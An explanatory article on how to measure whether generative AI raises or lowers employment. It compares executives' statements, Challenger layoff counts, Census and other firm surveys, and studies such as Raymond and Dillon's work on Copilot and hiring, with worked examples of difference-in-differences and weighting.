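# AI and hiring: what company reports and national statistics can show

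## What it means to say AI raised or lowered employment

Generative AI, software that writes text and computer code on request, came into wide use after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Economists have tried since then to measure whether it adds jobs or removes them, and the evidence seems to point in several directions. Nearly nine in ten of the 400 American chief executives in a KPMG survey expect to hire more workers, according to International Business Times' *Nearly 9 In 10 CEOs Expect To Hire More Workers Despite AI* (2026). Firms that spend heavily on AI employ about 10% more people over the two years after they start buying it than similar firms that have yet to start, as Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, found. And in the occupations more exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 stands 19% below where it would be had it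 kept pace with less exposed occupations, by the estimate of Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*

These findings can all be right, because they concern different quantities. People use the phrase "AI is boosting hiring" for at least five claims:

1. Employers take on more people. This is gross hiring, which counts arrivals and ignores departures.
2. A particular firm ends up with more workers. This is net employment, arrivals minus departures.
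3. Firms that use AI employ more people, relative to firms that do not.
4. An occupation, such as programming, employs more people across all firms.
5. The economy as a whole employs more people.

A hypothetical insurer with 1,000 employees hired 100 people last year, and 100 left. This year it buys AI tools, sets up a team to run them and hires 150 people, but 180 leave, many of them claims clerks whom it does not replace. Its chief executive can truthfully tell investors that hiring is up by half, even though the firm now has 970 employees, 3% fewer than before.

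Hiring can also fall without a visible change in headcount. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) studied 5,414 multinational firms as they bought GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers. After a year, adoption had cut quarterly hiring of technical workers by 29%, with no detectable change in departures or in total technical headcount. Hiring fell from about 55 technical workers a quarter to about 39, at firms with 8,000 employees on average, a drop equal to roughly 0.2% of the workforce each quarter. If departures hold steady, headcount must eventually fall too, but after one year the change is too small to detect. A study using only headcount data would therefore have missed a large drop in hiring that graduates looking for a first programming job might have noticed.

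Employment can also change differently within a firm, an occupation and the country as a whole. An employer that replaces twenty departing clerks with twenty analysts keeps the same headcount but reduces clerical employment. If a firm that uses AI grows by taking customers from a rival, employment among AI adopters rises, but the rival's job losses may cancel the gain in the national total.

### The comparison with a world without AI

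Saying that AI raised employment means that employment is higher than it would have been without AI. Economists call what would have happened without AI the counterfactual. Nobody observes it, so every figure for AI's effect depends on an estimate of it. Suppose an insurer that was losing business shrank from 1,000 employees to 970 in a year, but would have shrunk to 940 without its new AI tools. Then AI raised its employment by 30, even though its workforce fell.

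A simple before-and-after comparison therefore shows little about AI's effect on employment, especially since 2022. Among the firms in Raymond and Dillon's sample that never bought Copilot, the average monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7% in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024. Anyone who looked only at the buyers could have blamed Copilot for a decline that also happened at firms that never bought it.

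Researchers instead compare workers or firms that differ in their adoption of AI or their exposure to it. AI adoption means actual use of AI, which researchers measure through spending, survey answers or usage records. In *AI and Labor Markets*, Chandar (2025) asks whether a firm has adopted AI if one employee in a hundred uses it, or if staff use only the free version. The measured rate depends heavily on how researchers define adoption and whom they survey. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, puts the Census Bureau's figure at about 20% of US firms, while more than half the clients of Ramp, a corporate card and bill payment company, pay for AI.

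Estimates of AI use also depend on how firms are weighted. In a Census survey covering November 2025 to January 2026, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function. That figure is firm-weighted, meaning every firm counts equally. The employment-weighted figure, which counts each firm in proportion to its workers, was higher, at 32%, because large firms adopt AI more often.

An AI exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do, or how much of it people already use AI for, whether or not a given employer has bought any AI. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors use one score based on the model GPT-4's ratings of job tasks and another based on what people ask Anthropic's model Claude to do. Scores of potential and scores of use can differ widely. Kharazian and colleagues cite research that judged 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations feasible for AI but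 found meaningful use in only 33%. They also point out that the main weakness of exposure scores for studying firms is that two companies with identical staff get identical scores, even if one has rebuilt its work around AI and the other has banned it. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* warns that until researchers agree on definitions of exposure, usage and adoption, their findings may depend heavily on which definitions they use.

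### Selection and difference-in-differences

Comparing adopters with other firms can mislead because firms choose whether to adopt. A selection effect is a difference between the two groups that existed before adoption and can be mistaken for its result. In the Ramp data, the median adopter's workforce had grown by 6.0% in the year before it began buying AI, against 1.6% for firms that never bought any. Early Copilot buyers were also already hiring more people each month before the product existed.

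*Position: Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem* (2026) notes that labour shortages and shifts in demand can also drive investment in AI. A firm that cannot fill its vacancies may buy software for that reason, and a researcher who sees only the purchase and the unfilled jobs may reverse cause and effect.

The commonest remedy is difference-in-differences. It compares the change in a treated group, here the adopters, with the change in an untreated group over the same period. With invented figures for average headcount:

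| | Before adoption | After adoption | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 120 | 132 | +12 |
| Other firms | 100 | 105 | +5 |
| Gap | 20 | 27 | +7 |

Comparing adopters with other firms only after adoption gives an estimated effect of 27 jobs per firm, but adopters already had 20 more jobs than the others beforehand. Looking only at adopters, which grew from 120 jobs to 132, gives an estimate of 12, but other firms also grew, by 5 jobs. Difference-in-differences assumes that adopters would have grown by the same 5 jobs without AI. The counterfactual is therefore 120 + 5 = 125, and the estimated effect is 132 − 125 = 7 jobs.

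The calculation depends on the assumption of parallel trends, which means that without the treatment, both groups would have changed by the same amount. The groups need not be the same size. Researchers cannot test this assumption directly because nobody observes what would have happened without the treatment. Instead, they check earlier years for a pre-trend, a gap between the groups that was already widening or narrowing before the treatment. Suppose that in the year before adoption the adopters had grown from 112 to 120 jobs and the others from 99 to 100. The gap was already widening by 7 jobs a year, and if that would have continued without AI, AI's effect was zero.

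Similar trends in the two groups before adoption are reassuring, but something other than AI may have hit one group at the moment of adoption. The same problem arises when researchers compare occupations instead of firms. They assume that more exposed and less exposed occupations would have followed similar trends without AI, which looks doubtful for programmers. Raymond and Dillon estimate that shocks specific to these occupations, and unrelated to adoption, account for at least half of the drop in technical hiring after 2022.

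### Why theory leaves the sign open

Economic theory alone does not determine whether AI raises or lowers employment, because AI affects employment in several ways at once. When AI does a task that a worker used to do, the firm needs less labour for the same output, which is called the substitution effect. The scale effect works in the opposite direction, because cheaper production allows lower prices, which increase sales and therefore the amount of work needed. AI can also create new tasks, such as checking a model's output. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this reinstatement and argue that it always raises the demand for labour. They attribute the slower growth of US employment over the three decades before their paper to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

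Leaving new tasks aside, employment rises if demand grows more than enough to offset the labour saved on each unit of output. Suppose a firm needs 100 people to produce 100 units, and AI lets 80 people do it. If sales stay at 100 units, the firm needs 20 fewer people. If sales rise to 125 units, it needs 100 people again, and at 140 units it needs 112.

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, writes employment in an industry as L = D(p)/A, where L is the number of workers, A is output per worker, and D(p) is the quantity customers buy at price p. In a competitive market the price is the wage divided by A, so a rise in A lowers the price as well as the labour needed per unit. The net effect on jobs depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Better technology adds jobs in the industry if this elasticity is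 above one and removes them if it is below one.

Output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, but employment grew because people bought a hundred times as much cloth. Later, when most people had all the cloth they wanted, further price cuts increased sales only slightly. Production jobs in the broadwoven textile industry fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, partly because of foreign competition. In Bessen's model, the same technology can raise employment in a young industry and cut it in a mature one.

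Bessen's threshold of one depends on technology making workers more productive without taking over their jobs entirely. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI workers compete with people for whole positions. With an elasticity of 1.5, which is above Bessen's threshold, unemployment still rose by 7.2 percentage points. At elasticities of 4 and 8, it rose by 0.7 and 0.3 points. These results come from a model economy, but they show how much the estimated effect on employment depends on what one assumes AI replaces.

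Experiments on individual tasks also cannot show whether AI raises or lowers employment, because a firm may need fewer workers of a given kind even as those workers become much more productive. SIEPR reports that an AI assistant in one call centre raised productivity by 15% overall and by 30% among novices and less skilled staff. But in Raymond and Dillon's study, hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40% at firms that adopted Copilot early because a scheduled contract review made it easy.

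### What the main US sources count

That leaves the question to data, and the five main American sources count different things.

| Source | What it counts | What it shows about workers |
|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey | People with jobs, including the self-employed; someone with two jobs counts once | Age and occupation, from a sample of households |
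| Current Employment Statistics, the monthly employer payroll survey | Jobs on employers' payrolls; someone with two jobs can count twice | Industry, but neither age nor occupation |
| Quarterly Workforce Indicators | Jobs, hires and separations, mostly from state unemployment-insurance records | Age, industry and place, but no occupation |
| Private payroll records, such as those of ADP | Employees of the payroll company's clients | Age and job title |
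| Online career profiles, such as those Revelio Labs collects | Jobs that people list on public professional profiles, with dates | Employer, job title and seniority |

The household survey records both age and occupation, so researchers can use it to look for harm to young workers, but it includes few people in narrow groups such as programmers under 26, as Chandar notes. ADP's records cover far more people. The company runs payroll for one in six US workers, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), and Brynjolfsson and colleagues follow between 3.5 and 5 million of them each month.

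Their sample is large, but it is a balanced panel, which includes only firms present in every month and leaves out those that opened or closed along the way. Surviving firms tend to grow faster, and employment in the panel has grown faster than in national statistics. Career profiles are skewed in a different way, because people in some occupations post them much more than people in others. Revelio tries to correct for this by weighting.

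None of these sources routinely records whether an employer uses AI, so researchers have to get that information elsewhere. Kharazian and colleagues match Ramp's payment records to Revelio's profiles firm by firm, and Raymond and Dillon do the same with GitHub's sales records, so both studies can examine adoption. The ADP study attaches exposure scores to job titles. The Quarterly Workforce Indicators have no job titles, so a 2026 study by Lee Tucker at the Census Bureau compares more and less exposed industries within states. An exposed industry's figures also include its cleaners and drivers.

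## What executives report about AI and hiring

None of those sources records why an employer filled or cut a job. Executives give reasons in interviews, layoff notices and calls with investors, and those reasons changed considerably between late 2025 and late 2026.

### From job cuts to hiring plans

In October 2025 American employers blamed AI for 31,039 job cuts, nearly two thirds of the total they had blamed on it so far that year, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2025). Challenger is an outplacement firm, which employers pay to help laid-off staff find other work. It tracks the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give.

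In December 2025, the Yale School of Management gathered chief executives in New York and asked about their plans for 2026. About 66% planned to cut staff or keep headcount level, according to the Wall Street Journal article *Companies Are Outlining Plans for 2026. Hiring Isn't One of Them* (Cutter, 2025). The e-commerce company Shopify and the financial company Chime had already promised to keep headcount roughly flat. In February 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, predicted that AI would fully automate the tasks of accountants, lawyers and other white-collar workers within 12 to 18 months. The Chinese financial site CFi.CN reported in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) that the technology companies Block, Snap and Atlassian cited AI for large layoffs during the year. CME Group (2026) reported that Challenger's monthly figure for job cuts blamed on AI peaked for the year in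 May, at 38,579.

By then some who had predicted heavy job losses were backing away from those predictions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May that AI had eliminated fewer entry-level office jobs than he had expected by that point, and that his "intuitions were just off". In June Suleyman said he expected AI to help office workers complete tasks rather than replace their roles. Mousicos (2026) collected both statements in *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*. In July Chip Cutter, who had reported the hiring freeze in December, published *Big Companies Are Starting to Hire Again* in the Wall Street Journal. Employers announced plans to hire 107,500 people between January and July, 25% more than a year earlier and the most for those months since 2023, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026).

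Few of these executives said that AI creates jobs. The chief executives in the KPMG survey expected to hire "despite AI", in the words of the headline about them. Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, said the new demand came from factories and from industries such as aerospace and energy, where people work "on a floor rather than a screen". If an aircraft maker hires more machinists, that shows AI has not stopped it from hiring, but it doesn't show that AI caused the hiring.

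Executives were still announcing cuts in November 2026. Procter & Gamble said it would cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs by 2030, partly because of AI, and the insurer Allstate cited AI as a factor in its job cuts, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000* (2026). Insurers announced 5,711 cuts that month, the industry's highest monthly total on record, above the previous high of November 2008 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). A month earlier, job openings in finance and insurance had risen by 162,000 (Irwin, 2026, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*). The two figures are compatible because an industry can advertise for some kinds of workers while planning to do without others.

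### Booz Allen's hiring and its headcount

An executive can truthfully say that a company needs to hire faster even when its workforce has shrunk. In July 2026, Kristine Martin Anderson, chief operating officer of Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm that works mainly for the US government, spoke of the need to "accelerate hiring" on a call with investors (AllMind, *Q1 2027 Booz Allen Hamilton Holding Corp Earnings Call*). The company then had about 30,900 employees, 7.5% fewer than a year before.

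Booz Allen's headcount fell 7.5% over the year to 30,900, which implies that it started at about 33,400 and that about 2,500 more people left than joined. If the company had hired 2,000 more people that year and departures had stayed the same, headcount would still have fallen by about 500. Anderson could therefore have sincerely called for much faster hiring, and gotten it, while headcount kept falling.

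The company had been shrinking for more than a year. In May 2025 it announced a 7% cut, nearly all of it in the civil business, which serves agencies outside defence and intelligence. Anderson told investors that July that the company saw the cut as a "onetime reset", according to Washington Technology's *Booz Allen's AI blueprint for customers and the company itself* (2025). The 7.5% decline came on top of that cut, and together they took the workforce from roughly 36,000 to 30,900, a loss of about 14%. The layoff itself may still have been a one-time event, because a workforce can also shrink when people resign and nobody replaces them, but the company's workforce continued to shrink after her statement.

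Federal contracts explain Booz Allen's cuts better than AI does. Revenue in its civil business had fallen 13% in a year by mid-2025, according to MarketBeat's *Booz Allen Hamilton Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. A $39 billion backlog of orders, reported in GovCon Wire's *Booz Allen Posts $2.8B in Q1 FY 2027 Revenue* (2026), can also explain the later hiring without AI. At $2.8 billion a quarter, that backlog is about three and a half years of revenue.

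AI could still have raised or lowered Booz Allen's headcount. The company was counting on sales of AI services to return its civil business to growth, which would require more staff, but it also uses AI internally, which could reduce the number it needs. Company revenue fell 4.2% over the year in which headcount fell 7.5%, so revenue per employee rose by roughly 3.5%. That could have happened because AI let each consultant do more, or because the company passed more work to subcontractors or cut support staff whose time it does not bill to clients. Anderson's remark is good evidence that Booz Allen wanted to hire more people, but it doesn't establish whether total employment would rise, and it provides little evidence about AI's effect.

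### What executives know

Executives nonetheless have information that no dataset holds. A payroll file can show that a clerk left and wasn't replaced, but not whether the manager is still looking for someone, has lost the budget or has decided that software will do the work. The manager knows the reason and may disclose it. Shopify and Chime, for example, promised to keep headcount flat, a decision that can be carried out without layoffs and would be very hard to identify in official statistics.

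Executives also know their companies' plans before the results appear in official records. Procter & Gamble's plan runs to 2030, so payroll records will take about four years to show all of it. Official figures on past events also arrive late and are then revised. In November 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of August's layoffs and discharges by 127,000, to 1.8 million (*Job Openings and Labor Turnover Summary*, 2026). An executive who lies to investors about the business runs a legal risk, although American securities law gives forecasts a good deal of protection.

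Executives' statements are therefore good evidence of their own plans but weaker evidence of AI's effect on employment, partly because of who gets asked. Reporters and analysts follow large listed companies, and small firms don't hold earnings calls. At the Yale event, only a third of leaders planned to hire, while in the KPMG survey nearly nine in ten did. Some of that difference may reflect a real change of mood between December and the following year, but the surveys also asked different people, so it is impossible to tell how much. The next section covers representative surveys of firms, which address this problem.

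Executives also have to consider how their audiences will react. Andy Challenger said in July 2026 that a company that blames AI for layoffs may please investors but put off staff and potential recruits. He added that companies had gone from hedging about AI to citing it aggressively, and that he expected them to become more careful again as regulation takes shape. If he is right, the number of layoffs blamed on AI can rise or fall without any change in what AI does. Altman and Suleyman have a further interest because their companies sell the technology. They can advertise its power by forecasting mass automation, or reassure customers and governments with a milder forecast. Altman's admission in May is somewhat credible because he conceded an error, but it was also convenient for him.

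Even honest executives can't observe how many people their firms would have hired without AI. Anderson can compare Booz Allen's hiring this year with last year's, but that doesn't show how much of the difference AI caused. The typical buyer in the Ramp data was already growing when it bought AI tools, and the chief executive of such a firm may sincerely credit the tools with jobs that the firm would have added anyway. Executives also rarely see the jobs that a rival cuts after losing business to them.

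### Layoffs blamed on AI

An employer who blames AI for a layoff is claiming that the jobs would have survived without it, and that claim warrants scepticism. "AI" in such announcements can mean that software already does the work, or only that the employer expects it to.

Other employers cut staff to free money for AI. ComSoc Techblog's *Big Tech AI spending binge results in massive job cuts!* (2026) describes technology and telecoms companies doing this to fund AI infrastructure. It reports that Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were on course to spend a combined $674 billion in 2026, more than double their 2024 level, with most of it going to AI. AI causes these layoffs in a sense, but spending on a new factory or an acquisition could do the same, and the work those people did may still need doing.

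AI may also have had little to do with the layoffs. O'Brien (2025), in *Laying off workers because of AI is more of a fashionable excuse*, reported for the Associated Press that technology companies were using talk of AI to signal efficiency to Wall Street. His story, which MarketBeat (2025) also carried, drew on a study by the job site Indeed. Technology job postings in July 2025 were 36% below their early 2020 level, and Indeed judged AI to be one factor in the failure to recover, though not the most obvious one. This makes it plausible that the industry as a whole was using AI as an excuse, but showing that a particular company gave a false reason would take internal documents or evidence that nobody there was using AI for the work in question.

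Challenger's totals are consistent with relabelling but don't prove it. In the first eleven months of 2026, employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts, up 160% on the same months of 2025, while announced cuts for all reasons fell 41%, to 692,510. Much of that fall came from the federal government, which had made enormous cuts in 2025, but Blumenfeld's figures imply a drop of more than a fifth even with government excluded. If companies had simply begun to describe ordinary cost-cutting as AI, the AI total would rise and the overall total would not, as happened. The totals would also move this way if AI were displacing more people while other pressures on employers eased.

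Challenger also has to judge which cuts count as AI-related, as two cases from July 2026 show. Visa said it would cut 7% of its staff in a drive for efficiency, and that AI would change how its people work. Challenger attributed those cuts to AI, although Visa was describing a future change. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated 12 nursing posts in utilization review, which checks whether treatment is necessary, after it adopted software from Datavant. The nurses' union said the hospital was replacing people with AI, which hospital leaders called misleading. Datavant advertises its AI tools, but the hospital had not made clear which product it was using, so Challenger filed the cuts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)".

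The Montefiore jobs may well be closer than Visa's to what most people mean by AI taking a job, but the AI total excludes them. In 2025 Challenger put 20,219 cuts in its "possibly AI" category and attributed 54,836 to AI outright. Counting both would have raised that year's AI total by 37%.

### The Challenger count in proportion

A total of 142,393 cuts is about as many people as American employers lay off or dismiss every few days. The official measure, layoffs and discharges, covers all separations that the employer initiates. It stood at 1.7 million in May 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), and at 1.6 million in October, according to webindia123's *US job openings remain largely unchanged at 7.7 million in October* (2026).

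| Period in 2026 | Announced cuts blamed on AI, per month | Layoffs and discharges, per month | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to July, average | 16,100 | about 1.7 million | 0.9% |
| January to November, average | 12,900 | about 1.7 million | 0.8% |
| May, the peak | 38,579 | 1.7 million | 2.3% |
| October | 1,265 | 1.6 million | 0.1% |

Over the first seven months of the year, the cuts that employers blamed on AI equalled about 1% of the workers they let go. The statisticians revised their estimate for August alone by 127,000, which is more than all the AI cuts Challenger counted from January to October. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data firm Lightcast, rejected the idea that AI is replacing workers on a mass scale, telling Human Resources Director that "we are not seeing that in the labor data" (*AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026).

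The ratio gives a sense of scale, but it is not the share of layoffs that AI causes. It divides announced cuts, some of which take years or never happen, by layoffs that have already taken place. Procter & Gamble's plan probably accounts for much of November's jump, since consumer-products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month and employers in Ohio, where the company has its headquarters, announced 15,790. The plan would cut 15,000 jobs by 2030, or about 300 a month, but Challenger counts them all in the month of the announcement. Carrier Management (2025) noted that announced cuts through October 2025 were up 65% on the year before, while actual layoffs had stayed low in the official data then available. In October 2026, layoffs in the information sector, which includes software and media companies, rose by 25,000, but Challenger recorded almost no cuts blamed on AI. Those layoffs may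 have had nothing to do with AI, or some employers may have cut jobs because of AI without saying so.

The largest omission from counts of job cuts blamed on AI is jobs that employers never open, since these produce no layoff notices. American employers hire about 5.4 million people a month. If AI led them to leave 1% of those jobs unfilled, 54,000 fewer people would be hired each month, more than three times the monthly average of cuts that employers blamed on AI up to July.

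Technology companies show signs of this kind of restraint. Hiring of new graduates and other entry-level staff at twelve large ones has fallen by about 65% since 2019, according to figures from the investment firm SignalFire reported in Startup Fortune's *Big Tech Quietly Stopped Hiring Junior Coders, and the Data Proves It* (2026). Alphabet and Meta did not need to announce a mass firing of junior engineers for this to happen. The comparison starts three years before ChatGPT, so it also covers the industry's pandemic boom and the slump that followed, and AI's part in the decline could be small. Raymond and Dillon's study of Copilot buyers is better evidence. It found a drop in hiring with no detectable rise in departures, which would have added nothing to Challenger's count.

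## Surveys that ask firms how AI changed their headcount

Reporters quote companies that have something to announce, and Challenger counts only employers that announce cuts, so neither source shows how many companies had nothing to report. A probability sample does, because statisticians select firms at random from a list of all businesses. Every firm has a known chance of selection, and firms where AI changed nothing are counted in the total.

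The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is one survey that asks firms how AI changed their headcount. The bureau asks a sample of about 1.2 million American employers outside farming to respond once every 12 weeks for a year. The survey has included questions about AI since 2023. From November 2025 to February 2026 it included a longer set, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results.

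In Goldschlag (2026), *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, more than 95% of firms reported that AI had not changed their employment. Only 2% reported a decrease, and about as many reported an increase. One likely reason is that most firms use AI lightly. Bonney and colleagues found that, among firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT, and 66% use it only to help workers with their tasks, without replacing any tasks or creating new ones. Decreases were more common at firms that used AI in more functions and had invested more in changing their operations around it. This may mean that job cuts will spread as firms use AI more heavily, or that firms already planning to cut costs bought AI as part of the plan.

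About 117,000 businesses answered the longer set of questions, a response rate of around 10%. With that many answers, chance would move a 2% share by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The low response rate could cause a larger error, and a bigger sample wouldn't fix it. If firms that had cut staff because of AI were half as likely to answer as other firms, a true share of 4% would appear as about 2%.

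The answers also give only the direction of the change, not its size, so a bakery that adds one person and a bank that cuts 5,000 each count as one firm. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers, according to figures in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen 2026). Nothing suggests that the 2% of firms that reported a decrease include all of these large firms, but they could, so the share of firms reporting a cut puts almost no limit on the number of jobs cut.

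### Realised and expected effects in four countries

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 6,000 senior executives roughly how much AI had changed employment at their firms, and in which direction. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026 in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. The American and British panels recruit members by telephone, confirm their jobs and don't pay them, which helps keep out the impostors who fill in paid online surveys. Executives chose among five answers, from a rise in employment of more than 5% to a fall of more than 5%. The researchers counted each small change as 2.5% and each large one as 7.5%, so an executive who thought AI had cut staff by 1% counts as a 2.5% cut in the average.

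More than 90% of respondents reported that AI had no effect on their firm's employment over the previous three years. The average effect was −0.14% in the UK, −0.09% in the US (9 fewer jobs per 10,000), +0.07% in Germany and +0.32% in Australia.

The same executives expected AI to have a much larger effect over the next three years, cutting employment at their firms by an average of 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. The predicted cuts were larger in the UK (1.4%) and the US (1.2%). Even so, 63% of the executives expected no effect. The researchers asked some of the British executives who expected cuts how they would happen, and these executives attributed about two thirds of the reduction to hiring fewer people.

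American employees who answered the same question expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. Executives control hiring budgets, so their forecast is probably the better guide to their firms' plans. But Allen suggests senior leaders may feel pressure to present AI as a source of efficiency. Neither group's forecast includes jobs at firms that don't exist yet.

### Why measured adoption runs from 18% to 78%

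In the American part of Yotzov and colleagues' survey, 78% of firms used AI, while the Census Bureau's figure for almost the same weeks was 18%. Allen thinks the main cause of the gap is probably that the two surveys sample and weight firms differently. The Census figure counts every firm equally, while the 78% weights firms by employment. But Bonney and colleagues' employment-weighted figure is only 32%, so weighting accounts for 14 of the 60 percentage points between the surveys.

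Question wording accounts for more of the gap. Yotzov and colleagues gave executives a list of technologies that included robotics and autonomous vehicles, and counted a firm as a user if it had any of them. Only 54% of American firms, again weighted by employment, used large language models to generate text. This fairly narrow measure of generative AI still differs from the Census figure by 22 points.

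Some of the remainder may come from differences in who answers. The Census form can reach an employee who doesn't know what other departments use, and about one respondent in ten answers "do not know". Senior executives know more about company purchases but have more reason to look up to date. Allen also suggests that Census respondents may take the question to mean substantial use, since the bureau originally designed it that way. No one has measured how much each of these factors contributes.

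Census Bureau figures show how much a survey's results can depend on its wording. Until November 17, 2025, the bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", which left out a factory that used it only to write advertisements. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Grundy and Breaux, 2026) explains that the bureau then began asking about use in any business function. Measured use rose from 10% in September to 17.3% in November, according to Goldschlag, and more than doubled in manufacturing. Most of the increase came from the new question, so joining the two series on one chart would exaggerate the growth in adoption.

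### When small firms grow and large firms shrink

Weighting can also reverse the sign of AI's estimated effect on employment. Suppose an economy has ten firms and 1,000 workers, and AI causes these changes:

| | Firms | Workers per firm | Change per firm | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firms | 9 | 20 | +1 (+5%) | +9 |
| Large firm | 1 | 820 | −41 (−5%) | −41 |
| Total | 10 | | | −32 |

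In a hypothetical economy of ten firms, AI leads nine firms with 20 workers each to add one worker, and the tenth, with 820 workers, to cut 41. The firm-weighted effect, which describes the typical employer, is (9 × 5% − 5%) / 10 = +4%. The employment-weighted effect, which describes the change in the total number of jobs, is −32 / 1,000 = −3.2%. A survey that asked only about direction would find that AI had raised employment at 90% of firms, even though the economy had lost 32 jobs.

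For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed 734 American financial executives around the end of 2025, most of them through a quarterly survey that Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. The executives estimated that AI had about zero effect on their firms' employment in 2025. For 2026, those at firms with 500 or more employees expected AI to cut employment by 0.70%, while those at smaller firms expected it to raise employment by 0.08%.

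Baslandze and colleagues weight these answers by employment, adjust for sector, and estimate a loss of about 502,000 jobs, just under 0.4% of the workforce, with a 95% confidence interval of 262,000 to 741,000. A firm-weighted average would be about +0.07%, because fewer than one in a hundred American firms have 500 or more employees. The confidence interval covers only chance variation among respondents, and the survey is not a probability sample. The researchers got answers from 24% of their regular panel, or 45% of its recently active members, and added 132 executives through professional networks and Duke's alumni.

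The executives also expected the share of employees in routine clerical work to fall by more than two percentage points by 2028, mostly at large firms, and skilled technical roles to grow, mostly at small ones. If they are right, many of the new jobs will be at different employers from the old ones and require different skills.

### Heavy users in Europe

Researchers can ask whether a firm uses AI, ask separately whether its workforce grew, and compare the answers, so executives don't have to estimate AI's effect themselves. Lebastard and Sondermann (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, did this for the European Central Bank with a survey of about 5,000 euro area firms. They adjusted for firm size, age, sector and country, and for business conditions such as sales, profits and investment.

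The survey showed no significant difference in hiring between firms that used AI and firms that didn't. But firms that used AI heavily were about 4% more likely to be taking on staff, and firms that invested in it were nearly 2% more likely. The 4% is a difference in the chance that a firm's workforce grew, so it doesn't measure how many people those firms added. Small firms accounted for the result, and AI made no difference to employment at large firms. The ECB has since pointed out that very few euro area firms use AI intensively, so the finding about heavy users describes a small minority of employers.

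Firms that used AI for research and innovation tended to add workers, while those that used it to reduce labour costs hired less and laid off more. Only 15% of firms using AI gave reducing labour costs as a reason.

Selection effects could explain some of the heavy users' hiring, because firms that already planned to expand may be more likely to use AI heavily, and adjusting for current sales and investment only partly accounts for those plans. Adjusting for sales could also make the estimate too low. If AI helps a firm win customers and the firm hires people to serve them, comparing it only with firms whose sales grew equally fast removes that part of AI's effect.

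The European result and the more pessimistic forecasts also cover different periods. Lebastard and Sondermann looked at current hiring and plans for the next year, whereas Yotzov and colleagues asked firms for forecasts over three years. A survey by the German research institute ifo, which Lebastard and Sondermann cite, found that many German companies expected AI to lead to job cuts within five years.

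### How far to trust an executive's estimate

An executive who reports that AI changed headcount by 2% has estimated, usually from memory, how many people the firm would have employed without it. This is easiest soon after the firm adopts AI. If an insurer installs claims-reading software in January and leaves three clerical vacancies unfilled in March, the manager knows why. Five years later, the insurer may have reorganised the claims department, replaced its other software and entered two new markets. Goldschlag argues that the longer firms use AI, the harder it will be for them to separate its effect from that of such accompanying investments, so their self-assessments will become less useful over time.

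Executives' answers about employment in the CFO survey were reasonably consistent. Those who named roles that AI would replace expected it to cut their firms' employment by 0.55% in 2026, while those who said it would replace none expected a gain of 0.22%. Their answers about productivity were less consistent. They reported that AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025, but their figures for AI's effect on revenue and employment imply a gain of only 0.6%. Baslandze and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to delay, since a team may work faster months before the company earns more. Executives may also overrate a tool they have just paid for.

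Business conditions also affect firms' answers. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) uses a survey of German managers by the research institute ZEW. Among firms with sustained revenue growth, 11.3% expected AI to increase their hiring of entry-level staff over the next two years, compared with 4.5% of other firms. Optimism alone can't explain this, because the growing firms were also more likely to expect a decrease. They may do more hiring overall, which would give AI more scope to raise or lower it.

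The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has surveyed firms in its region about AI every August since 2024, which allows a rough comparison of forecasts with outcomes. In 2024 about 13% of service firms using AI expected to lay off workers because of it within six months. A year later only 1% reported having done so in the previous six months, according to the New York Fed's *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025). The next round of forecasts can be set against the New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026):

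| Service firms' response to AI | Expected in August 2025 for the next six months | Reported in August 2026 for the previous six months |
|---|---|---|
| Lay off workers | 13% | 4% |
| Hire fewer workers | nearly 25% | about 15% |
| Hire more workers | 10% to 15% | about 13% |

Firms again predicted more layoffs than they later reported, but their forecasts of extra hiring were about right. However, the forecasts covered the period up to about February 2026 and the reports covered the period from then on, so a layoff in December 2025 would have made a forecast correct without appearing in the last column. The figures are also noisy. In 2024, 10% of service firms using AI reported recent layoffs because of it. A year later the share was 1%, a drop that is hard to explain given that AI use had spread.

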